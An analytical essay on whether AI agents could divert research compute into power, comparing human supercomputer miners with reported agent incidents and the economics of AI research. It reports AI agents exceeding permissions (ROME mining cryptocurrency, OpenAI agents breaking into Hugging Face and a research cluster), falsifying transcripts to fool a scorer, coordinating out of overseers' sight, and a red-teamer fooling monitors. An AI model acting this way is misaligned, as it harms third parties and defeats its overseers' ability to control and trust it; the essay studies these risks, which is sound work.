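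The comparison is much weaker for deterrence. Courts and employers can threaten a person with prison, unemployment or disgrace, but a developer can only threaten an agent with measures such as retraining or shutdown, which will deter it only if it has goals that these would frustrate. In the calculation above, an agent with no such goals would divert compute however small its chance of success.

However, deterrence could sometimes work better on agents than on people. The American centres froze the accounts of the user's entire research group. A developer that caught one agent misusing compute could similarly suspend every copy of the same model. A misaligned model that planned ahead would therefore risk much more than one job, unless its developer was about to replace it anyway.

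Agents are also much faster. The CSIRO contractor took over a month to run his 2,903 scripts. SkyPilot's agent would submit that many jobs in just over a day at the rate it worked. One percent of OpenAI's research compute is worth at least $250 million a year, and agents directing that share would use $152,000 of it in little more than five hours. The American centre stepped in quickly by human standards, on a weekend, but a developer with such agents might need to respond within minutes.

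The difference in motive is probably the most important. The miners seem to have wanted money, and the timing of several cases fits this. The Harvard operation coincided with an expected jump in the price of Dogecoin. Bitcoin's price had recently peaked when the Sarov arrests became public in February 2018. That same month, Australian police investigated two IT workers at the Bureau of Meteorology over suspected mining, according to Information Age's *CSIRO cryptocurrency miner pleads guilty*. An institution could therefore guess when people would be most tempted to mine and what kind of program to look for.

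A misaligned agent might also want money, and could mine cryptocurrency to get it. But it might have more use for the compute itself, for instance to train a successor that shared its goals. The low return on mining doesn't suggest that this would be inefficient, because the developer bought the chips to train models. The ratios of 6 and 12 cents apply only to mining, which is probably one of the worst ways to turn research compute into money.

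People's motives also vary more than those of copies of one model. If one researcher in a thousand would misuse a supercomputer, the other 999 would not, and they may notice and report the misuse. But if a developer runs a thousand copies of a misaligned model, all of them may be willing to misuse compute, including any copies that monitor the others.

### The cases nobody caught

All the mining cases above became public because somebody noticed, so they may not be typical. People who take a lot of compute, or take it clumsily, are more likely to end up in court records than people who take a little. These cases can't be used to calculate how many trusted users misuse compute or what share of them institutions catch.

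The American case is weak evidence that detection is unreliable. The user mined at two supercomputing centres and at his home institution, but only one of the three appears to have noticed on its own. The other two found the mining after that centre had raised the alarm and they knew whose account to examine. Without the strange connection that weekend, he might have kept mining at all three.

In 2014 a student at Imperial College London revealed that they had used the college's computers to mine about £20 of Dogecoin, according to the University of Salford's *Universities should ban Facebook before punishing Dogecoin mining*. Felix's *Imperial student mines Dogecoins* (2014) reported that these were ordinary desktop machines. The case became known because the student talked about it, while an AI agent deliberately diverting compute would have good reason to keep quiet.

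## AI agents that used computing resources without permission

During its training, an AI agent called ROME mined cryptocurrency on its developer's chips without permission, much as some human researchers had done before. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into another company's servers. Both cases support premise 4, that an agent can use compute for purposes other than the intended ones. How worrying they are depends largely on why the agents did it.

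### Three possible explanations

Suppose a research agent has a quota of 100 GPU-hours to improve a model, and it finds a way to use another 50 from a colleague's account. It might do this only to complete its task, in which case it would spend the extra hours on the assigned experiment and have no reason to take more once the model was good enough.

The agent might instead have learned to collect resources whenever it can, because extra compute, passwords or access helped it in many training tasks. It might then take the 50 hours even if 100 were plenty.

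The agent might instead have a lasting goal of its own, such as training a successor that shares its values. It would spend the computing hours on that goal, return to it in later tasks, and probably try to hide it from people.

These explanations can overlap, since a habit may begin as a forbidden shortcut that training accidentally rewarded. The best evidence for distinguishing them is what the agent did with the resource, whether it stopped using it once the task no longer required it, and whom it tried to deceive.

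### ROME's cryptocurrency mining

ROME is a model that carries out tasks such as repairing software by running commands on a computer. The Alibaba-affiliated team that built ROME trained it partly by reinforcement learning, according to the team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025). In each episode, ROME worked on a task in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what its commands could reach. The training system could run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, too many for people to watch.

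The team first noticed a problem early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations kept recurring at irregular times across several training runs. The team then compared the alert times with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was running code. It also found in the logs that ROME had started the steps that led to the traffic.

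ROME had diverted GPUs from training to mining. In another instance, it opened a connection to an outside address that could have let somebody bypass the company's defences. The team wrote that ROME had not been prompted to do either and that neither was necessary for its assigned tasks. It called the actions "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools while training it with reinforcement learning to score higher.

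That explanation is incomplete. Calling the mining "instrumental" implies that it served another goal, but digital coins would not help ROME repair software, and the team did not suggest another use for them. Reinforcement learning could have encouraged mining if ROME happened to mine during episodes that scored well for other reasons. ROME may also have imitated descriptions of mining in its training data.

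An outsider could still have been involved. The team drew training tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories. If one contained a hidden mining program, ROME could have started it while doing ordinary work, and a log of its commands might still show that ROME acted first. The team presumably had evidence against this, but its account of the incident includes no logs, none of the agent's reasoning, and no figures for coins mined or GPU-hours used.

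The agent doesn't seem to have mined cryptocurrency to complete its assigned task, because the mining didn't help with the task. A learned habit is a somewhat better explanation, but an accident of training is about as plausible as a habit. Nothing in the paper suggests that the agent had a lasting goal, such as a plan for spending the coins.

The team responded by creating training tasks designed to prompt unsafe actions, such as a code-editing task that subtly steers the agent towards changing protected system files. The team then trained ROME on examples of an agent completing such tasks safely.

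Developers could also check an agent's actions against a list of what it may do. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a list of permitted addresses could have flagged ROME's outside connection if ROME had used a tool that records destinations. The same check would have missed the GPU use unless ROME had requested the GPUs through a monitored tool. Developers may therefore find it harder to notice diverted compute than forbidden network connections.

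### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking ExploitGym, an 898-task test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden text as proof. OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and it intended to keep the agents off the internet and, in most cases, away from each other.

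OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the main dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note for others in an internal software service |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents makes the service fail |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board after OpenAI rebuilds the service |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
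| 13 to 19 July | Agents attack OpenAI's internal networks and gain full control of a research cluster |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |

OpenAI could have acted earlier, because in late May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The people who dealt with the July failure did not know how significant this was. They removed the access they knew about, which also erased the messages. The agents had a new message board within days, so removing a resource achieved little while OpenAI did not understand how the agents were using it.

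OpenAI invited outsiders to study the attack on Hugging Face. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

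Each agent had its own budget and task. One agent concluded that its task was impossible, so it passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent went on to coordinate hundreds of others. Some agents with little budget left volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own results but give the group useful information. Others agreed under pressure from agents acting as recruiters.

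A limit on each agent's budget therefore may not limit what a group of agents can do. If a developer gives a thousand agents 100 GPU-hours each, it may expect a thousand small projects. Agents that can communicate could instead put most of the 100,000 GPU-hours into one project that nobody approved. OpenAI's agents pooled mostly inference compute, but the method doesn't seem specific to inference.

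The agents also used other people's machines. They took over an environment that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal and launched attacks from it, then ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. The OpenAI cluster they took over supported the virtual computers in which agents carry out their tasks. OpenAI's account does not describe the agents using the cluster to train a model or start more copies of themselves. Neither OpenAI nor METR published how much compute the agents misused, and OpenAI redacted some of the quantities in METR's report.

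### The OpenAI agents' motives

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded the agents were trying to complete their tests. In its own account, OpenAI identified four problems: agents cheated to get higher scores, kept working on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another.

The choice of tasks supports this conclusion. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents most involved were therefore mostly those with no apparent legitimate way to succeed.

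METR also found that the agents were trying to pass the test indirectly. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden texts without breaking into the software, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject texts obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how to fool this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed just by submitting the texts.

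Some agents also learned to falsify parts of their own records, and METR found altered commands or results in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. In the cases METR saw, agents that wrote about tampering were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people. This is evidence against a hidden long-term plan, which would have given the agents reason to deceive their developer. But a falsified record can mislead a human investigator even if the agent did not intend it to, so developers cannot rely on transcripts to show how agents used their compute.

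There is also good evidence that the agents acted partly from a learned habit. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began gathering access, credentials and information that might help the group. During one of the training runs behind the internal model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their environment, and training rewarded some of this behaviour. The habit and the task probably both contributed, since the agents gathered more than their own tasks required, but the group they were helping was still trying to pass the test.

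There is much less evidence that the agents had a lasting goal. In later tests, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they had the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. A firmly held goal would probably not depend so much on the setting, though a careful agent might behave better wherever it expected monitoring. The agents also disagreed with each other. A few refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data, but they were a minority. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

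METR's investigation covered the attack on Hugging Face up to 13 July but not the later break-in at OpenAI's research cluster, the part of the incident that most resembles an AI system seizing its developer's compute. The public therefore has no outside evidence about the motive for the break-in and has to rely on OpenAI's own investigation.

Many of the transcripts in the review ran to millions of tokens, so METR and Redwood used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read most of the material, which cost about $400,000 in API credits. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled it.

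OpenAI's test setup may be partly to blame. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* says it is unclear whether the agents or their environment were at fault for the messages, because OpenAI had given the agents access to the service they used to write them. This is a reasonable point about the messages, but it hardly excuses the break-ins, since according to METR the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned tasks and did it anyway.

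### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued while the largest planned runs stayed on hold.

Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI paused training again in late September. Agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions, in one case by posting public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

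Anthropic also slowed some of its work, temporarily halting reinforcement learning, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Mills and Sabin (2026) note in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its safeguards were followed. Kobie (2026) reports in *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* that the company had resumed testing its models under new security rules by 1 September.

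The incidents behind that pause involved outside computers, not Anthropic's own research compute. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic described three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, and a fourth incident in a British government test. The company blamed poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. These incidents are again closest to the first explanation, in which an agent pursues its assigned task by forbidden means.

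Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a delay of at least six weeks in the model's training, while CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a delay in its release. Dario Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

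### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Before these incidents became public, METR had investigated whether agents could misuse a developer's resources. Its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. METR studied each company's internal use of AI rather than a single model at its release. It wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which confidential information it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

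METR organised the evidence into means (the harmful actions agents can take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards).

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. An agent might therefore be able to start an unauthorised program but struggle to hide it.

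To study agents' motives, METR collected incidents from public documents, private company reports and its own tests. It rated how deceptive each agent had been and how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its limits, which could include acquiring or using resources not meant for it. Agents often deceived people or broke rules to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It had found plenty of evidence that agents used forbidden means to pursue a task, but much less that they had a lasting goal.

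METR found that the companies' monitoring systems caught many harmful actions but varied in quality. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned Claude could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. They would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been able to read his notes and planning. A model that has to write out its reasoning could be caught the same way, so monitoring that reasoning could be a strong safeguard for as long as models depend on writing it out.

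METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but could not hide one of significant scale from an active company investigation or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. Wiblin describes the finding more strongly, saying that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start such deployments in pursuit of independent goals, like acquiring more compute. METR, however, was describing a possibility and had not found models with such goals.

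The July incident fits METR's conclusion fairly well, although it was not quite a rogue deployment because OpenAI had started the runs itself. The agents worked together for eleven days before an alert exposed them, and OpenAI began stopping the tests the same day. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents therefore succeeded partly because OpenAI had left these tests unmonitored.

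### Limits of METR's report and its planned successor

The four companies could not veto METR's public report, but any participant could withdraw without public notice, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company did. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that companies removed some interesting supporting details.

METR tried to preserve its relationships with the companies, so it did not contest every redaction, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and these choices probably didn't change them much. But the choices do make it hard to tell from the report which company had the most serious problems.

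METR tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. It had apparently not published one by early December, though it had reviewed individual companies. For example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of that report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic requested no redactions, and METR expects different terms in future. METR had predicted in May that agents across the industry would become better at sustaining rogue deployments, but a review of one company's own report cannot show whether they have.

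### What the motives mean for research compute

In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), Moody calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. The evidence partly supports him, since the OpenAI agents were mostly trying to get a high score, as their training had encouraged. But the label makes little difference to a company whose servers the agents broke into, and Moody also treats the incidents as serious.

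A research agent could misuse compute even if it had no lasting goal and cared only about its assignment. Many research problems have no known solution, and some can't be solved, so research agents may often face the kind of task that led OpenAI's agents to cheat. More compute helps with almost any experiment, so an agent that has used up its quota without a result would have an obvious reason to look for more.

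This sort of misuse would be expensive and possibly dangerous to others, but it differs from the accumulation of power that premise 4 is meant to support. An agent that takes compute to finish an experiment has no use for it once the experiment ends. A learned habit of gathering resources is more worrying because it could continue from one task to the next, and the behaviour of OpenAI's agents suggests that training can produce such a habit.

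The remedy also depends on the explanation. OpenAI is training its models to report broken or impossible tasks and stop safely, which should help if agents cheat because they see no other way to succeed. It is also training them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and to keep to their original permissions even when they find new tools or passwords, which might weaken a habit of gathering resources. Neither kind of training would reliably stop an agent with a lasting goal, because the agent could learn to behave well in training and wait for a better opportunity. The developer would then have to rely on monitoring the agent and limiting its access.

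## Whether research compute can become power outside the developer

An agent with a lasting goal would still have to turn its compute into something useful outside the developer, because compute alone wouldn't let it pay suppliers or persuade officials. It might sell the compute, run more copies of a model, make the next model more capable, or gain influence over the developer through its research. Each route also requires something besides compute, which the agent would usually fail to get.

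### Money

An agent that sublet its chips could charge no more than roughly the market price, about $2.74 an hour for an H100. At that price, 1,000 H100s would bring in about $24 million a year. A seller that couldn't say who owned the machines would have to offer a large discount, so the agent might earn half that or less.

Mining cryptocurrency would pay much less. People who mined on institutional supercomputers made 5 to 12 cents per dollar of compute, equivalent to 14 to 33 cents per H100-hour today. This is only a rough guide, because they used older chips under different market conditions. Selling finished work, such as code, could pay more than subletting. Anthropic recently earned just over $2 of revenue per dollar of compute. At that ratio, an H100-hour would bring in about $5.50, though an anonymous seller would earn much less.

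Whatever it sold, the agent would need a customer, an account that could receive payment, and a connection from the research cluster to the outside, none of which compute provides. Banks usually want to know whom they are paying, and an unusual outside connection exposed one of the human miners. An agent that wanted to train or run models would gain nothing by selling chips and renting others. Selling makes sense mainly if the agent wants something only money can buy, such as help from people.

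A developer can make the same conversion openly. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. One of them expected companies to put some of their agents to work on economically valuable tasks and use the proceeds to get more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a feedback loop in which better models raise revenue, revenue pays for chips, and chips improve the models. The money belongs to the developer, but its agents may end up with a larger compute budget without having diverted anything. The loop is slower than one that relies on better algorithms alone, since the company has to earn or raise the money and then wait for the hardware.

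### More copies of a model

An agent could also use chips to run copies of itself or of another model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much work such copies could do. It estimates that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. At 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, OpenAI's inference compute could produce 20 million researcher-days of work every day. The paper allows for an error of about a factor of ten in either direction.

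That company-wide estimate also gives a rough figure for each chip. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If all of them had been generating those 10 trillion tokens, every 1,000 would have produced about 5.7 billion a day, enough for 11,500 researcher-days. Many of the chips run experiments, so the ones that run models must produce more. If half of them ran models, every 1,000 of those would produce enough for 23,000 researcher-days each day.

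Fewer copies than this would be running at any moment, because each one can work around the clock. A copy that produced 500,000 tokens every eight hours would produce 1.5 million a day. At that rate, 1,000 H100-equivalents could support about 3,800 copies, or 7,700 if half of OpenAI's chips ran models. The AI 2027 scenario implies a similar amount of work. If its 300,000 copies of Agent-4 ran on 6% of the compute forecast for late 2027, every 1,000 H100-equivalents would do the work of about 17,000 people. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the scenario is a forecast.

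These numbers assume that the agents are as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's models. If the agents are worse than experts, adding more may not help. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, criticises economic models in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Such models imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

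Even a few thousand mediocre workers could be useful to a misaligned agent, and 1,000 chips would be less than 0.1% of the compute at OpenAI or Anthropic. The copies might be easier to notice than the chips. Pistillo and colleagues report that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. If Anthropic's chips ran models at the same rate, another 3,800 copies would raise that number by 13%.

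To have much effect, the copies would also need outside accounts and people or companies willing to deal with them. The copies would stop running when the developer shut down the chips. To survive a shutdown, they would have to move to other hardware, where they would face the same costs as any escaped AI system.

### A more capable model

An agent could use its compute to secretly train its own model, or to improve the model its developer is going to train anyway.

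A model trained secretly on diverted compute would probably be much weaker than the developer's. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the whole difference by using their compute more efficiently. The most promising method, training on the outputs of a stronger model, probably narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. An agent that diverted 1% of its developer's research compute would start with a hundredfold gap.

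The agent might have access to the developer's code and model weights, which would be a large advantage over a rival company. Adapting an existing model takes much less compute than training one from scratch. Secret compute might therefore be enough to make a modified copy of the current model, but probably not to build one that could compete with the developer's next model.

If the agent improves the official model instead, the developer supplies the final training run and the agent doesn't need to hide anything. But it still needs good ideas, which compute doesn't guarantee. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes a test in which Codex repeated eight research tasks on H100s instead of less powerful A6000s. An automated reviewer's average score for its papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, probably because the agent was limited by poor experimental design. The tasks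 were small, however, so the result is weak evidence about whether more compute would help at a frontier developer.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that progress may also stall if agents can improve only part of the training process. Suppose two steps each take half of the compute needed to train a model. If agents eliminated the compute needed for one step, training would take half as much compute, and further work on that step would achieve nothing. Progress would come in a spurt that ended once the other step accounted for all the compute.

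### Substituting labour for experiments

The main disagreement about the capability route is whether abundant AI labour can speed up research when the number of chips stays fixed. In economic terms, the disagreement is about the elasticity of substitution between cognitive labour (thinking by people or AI systems) and research compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other.

If researchers' wages doubled relative to the price of compute, a company minimising its costs would use four times as much compute per researcher if the elasticity of substitution were 2. If the elasticity were 0.5, it would use only about 1.4 times as much, because compute would be a poor replacement for people. Economists call the inputs substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

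The usual model combines labour (L) and compute (K) into a single quantity of research effort. If both have equal weight, the formula is:

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ and σ is the elasticity

At an elasticity of exactly 1, research effort is the square root of K × L. The table starts with one unit of each input, which gives an effort of 1, and then multiplies labour by 100. The last two columns show the effect of the company then doubling either its compute or its labour.

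| Elasticity | 100 times the labour | Then twice the compute | Or twice the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 3.92 | 1.99 |
| 1 | 10 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 30.3 | 32.6 | 57.3 |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort. At 0.5, effort can at most double, no matter how many agents join or how fast they think.

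Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute in AI research, using data on wages, staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their baseline estimate is 2.58, which makes labour and compute good substitutes, but their alternative estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

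The two estimates differ because they measure compute differently. The baseline counts calculations, which became much cheaper relative to wages. Companies bought far more of them per employee, as one would expect if compute could replace labour. The alternative counts near-frontier experiments, meaning the number of training runs at the scale of a company's current models that its research compute could support.

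If calculations become 10 times cheaper while training runs become 100 times larger, each full-size experiment costs 10 times as much. In Whitfill and Wu's data, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. This suggests that they needed the experiments and couldn't use more people instead.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Epoch AI's later work on OpenAI's spending suggests a much higher share for research. A different ratio wouldn't affect the estimates if it stayed constant, but they could be badly wrong if it changed over the decade.

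The baseline estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute. One alternative method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes and complements. Whitfill and Wu call their findings inconclusive in the paper they co-wrote with Cunningham and others.

### The reply to the bottleneck objection

There is no good estimate for AI research, so sceptics have borrowed figures from other industries. Epoch AI, for instance, cited an elasticity of 0.7 for American manufacturing. With equal weights and fixed compute, that elasticity would limit AI research to about six times its current pace.

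In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson replies that factories are a poor guide to AI research. Studies of factories often cover only about twofold changes in the ratio of workers to machines, while automation could multiply the labour in AI research many thousands of times. They also measure the effect of adding more workers rather than smarter or faster ones. Finally, a company may find new ways of working that suit its new mix of inputs. This would take people years but might take fast AI systems only days or weeks.

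Davidson also argues that research needs experiments rather than compute itself. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. A sceptic could answer that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that these need more compute as models grow. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years. The world could therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments over time, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

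This is strong evidence against an elasticity of zero for near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because companies hired many more researchers over the same period, and the extra labour may have partly made up for fewer large experiments.

Davidson concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. Even at 0.83, research could go up to 32 times faster than today, so the bottleneck might not matter much until late in the process. He very tentatively gives a 10% to 40% chance that better software alone will increase effective training compute (compute adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms) at least 100,000-fold within a year.

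The researchers Forethought interviewed in March 2024 were somewhat less optimistic. They imagined a company that replaced each employee with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gave it 900 times as much cognitive labour. The company had extra compute to run the copies, but its compute for experiments and training grew at the usual rate. The researchers guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, and most saw the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint.

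With the table's equal weights, a twofold speed-up implies an elasticity of about 0.5, and a twentyfold speed-up about 0.93. The true elasticities could be higher, since the guesses may also allow for copies duplicating each other's work. The sample was very small, five people whom the interviewers recruited through their own contacts, but they had experience of the research in question, which manufacturing data don't cover.

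They disagreed most about how much better experiments could be. One thought that people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit any improvement. Another suggested that a few experiments produce most of the value, so an AI system that found more of them could get much more from the same compute. Jaffe and Sherburn have since tested a similar idea by having Opus 5.0 think longer and read more widely before choosing experiments. It became 1.38 times as compute-efficient as at its highest ordinary setting, while the total cost rose by 53%. The confidence interval for the efficiency gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the result is consistent with no improvement.

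### Whether small experiments are enough

Much of the dispute depends on whether small experiments predict what will work in large models. If they do, agents can test many ideas with little compute, and the bottleneck is mild. Otherwise, research has to wait for large runs, and only a few of those can happen at once.

Evidence is mixed on whether small experiments can identify methods that improve larger models. METR notes that Muon, a method for adjusting a model during training, was first developed for the NanoGPT contest and later became widely used. But METR also writes that it may take millions of dollars of compute to learn how a new method for the first stage of training truly affects a frontier model. Similarly, one of Forethought's interviewees said that training on human feedback works for GPT-3 but might not improve GPT-2, so an agent that tested the idea only on GPT-2 could have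 discarded one of the most useful methods in the field.

Research from 2026 has clarified the question but not settled it. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They write that software progress alone could not cause an intelligence explosion, in which years of advances take months or less, if experiments had to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. It is unclear whether experiments do have to grow this way.

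Tadepalli's model produces such an explosion in 49% of simulations, but that figure is not an estimate of how likely one is, and the model leaves out experimental compute. It does show another limit on running more copies. As AI systems learn to do more kinds of research task, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more work. Progress can keep accelerating only if models also come to need less compute for the same quality of work, and this requirement is the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations.

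Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point a model scored on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number, raised research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Even if AI had made researchers four times as productive over that period, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, the gain would be only about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but that the effect of each point is growing.

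The best guess from this evidence is probably that labour and compute are mild complements in frontier research. If so, agents could make research several times faster before a shortage of compute for experiments held them back.

### Control of the scarce input

If compute is the bottleneck, the power to choose experiments becomes more valuable. In the table's row for an elasticity of 0.5, once labour is abundant, doubling the compute nearly doubles research effort, while doubling the number of agents raises it by about half a percent. Whoever decides which experiments get the chips controls the input that determines the speed and direction of research. But in this case research overall is only about twice as fast as it was before the agents arrived.

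At an elasticity of 2, research is 30 times as fast, but doubling compute adds only 8% to that speed. An agent would then gain much more from running extra copies of itself than from controlling experiments. This makes it hard to combine the most alarming versions of the two claims, that AI research will become too fast for anyone to follow and that all of it will depend on the experiment budget.

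Slower progress would also make diversion harder. People would have more time to notice a problem, each experiment would be important enough to check, and an unexplained job would be more likely to draw a complaint. An agent that wanted to use scarce compute for its own ends would have more to gain from choosing among experiments the developer would approve.

### Influence over the developer

A developer relies partly on its own research to decide which methods to use, how to monitor its models and when to release them. If agents run that research, write the tools that measure the results and help train the next model, they can affect all of these decisions. Their influence can reach outside the developer even if they send nothing out themselves, because the developer releases the model or uses it to deal with customers and officials.

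In AI 2027, Agent-4 uses this route to make the next model serve Agent-4's interests. Pistillo and colleagues warn that this could become a "misalignment cycle", in which each misaligned agent helps to train a more capable misaligned successor and undermines the tests that might reveal the successor's misalignment.

The agent needs little compute for this beyond what its assigned work uses, but it needs the developer to trust it and give it a real part in decisions, and it needs a reliable way to pass on its goals. An agent that distorted too many results would also tend to produce a worse model, and the developer might replace it.

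People can still interrupt the cycle because senior staff decide whether to release a model. But they base that decision on evidence that agents increasingly produce and review. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them. Standard alignment tests have also recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers trained to be misaligned. Outside evaluators offer some protection if they can run their own tests and don't depend on the company's results, because an agent inside one developer has much less influence over how they work.

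### Effects that outlast the compute

Some of these routes require an agent to keep compute that the developer never meant it to use, while others use jobs that anyone at the company would approve.

| Route | Needs a lasting diversion | What remains if the developer cuts off the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Subletting chips or mining | Yes | Money already received, if the agent can still reach it |
| Running unapproved copies | Yes | Work already finished, and any copies that have moved elsewhere |
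| Training a secret model | Yes, possibly for months | Saved weights, normally on the developer's own machines |
| Improving the developer's next model | No | A better model, which the developer wants to keep |
| Influencing results, tools and successors | No | Whatever the developer has already adopted |

The developer's power to revoke compute is most useful against routes to power that depend on diverting compute. An agent that sublet 1,000 H100s for a week before anyone noticed would earn at most about $460,000. Once the developer revoked the compute, any copies of the agent running on it would stop at once unless they had moved to other hardware, and a half-trained secret model would be of little use. A short diversion could still do harm, for example if the copies used the compute to break into another company, but it would be a poor way to build lasting power.

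Revocation does much less against an agent that works through approved jobs. By the time anyone suspects a problem, the agent's results may have influenced many later experiments and several models. The developer would have to work out which results to distrust and perhaps retrain any models that depended on them. Chan and colleagues note that a single frontier training run can take three months or more.

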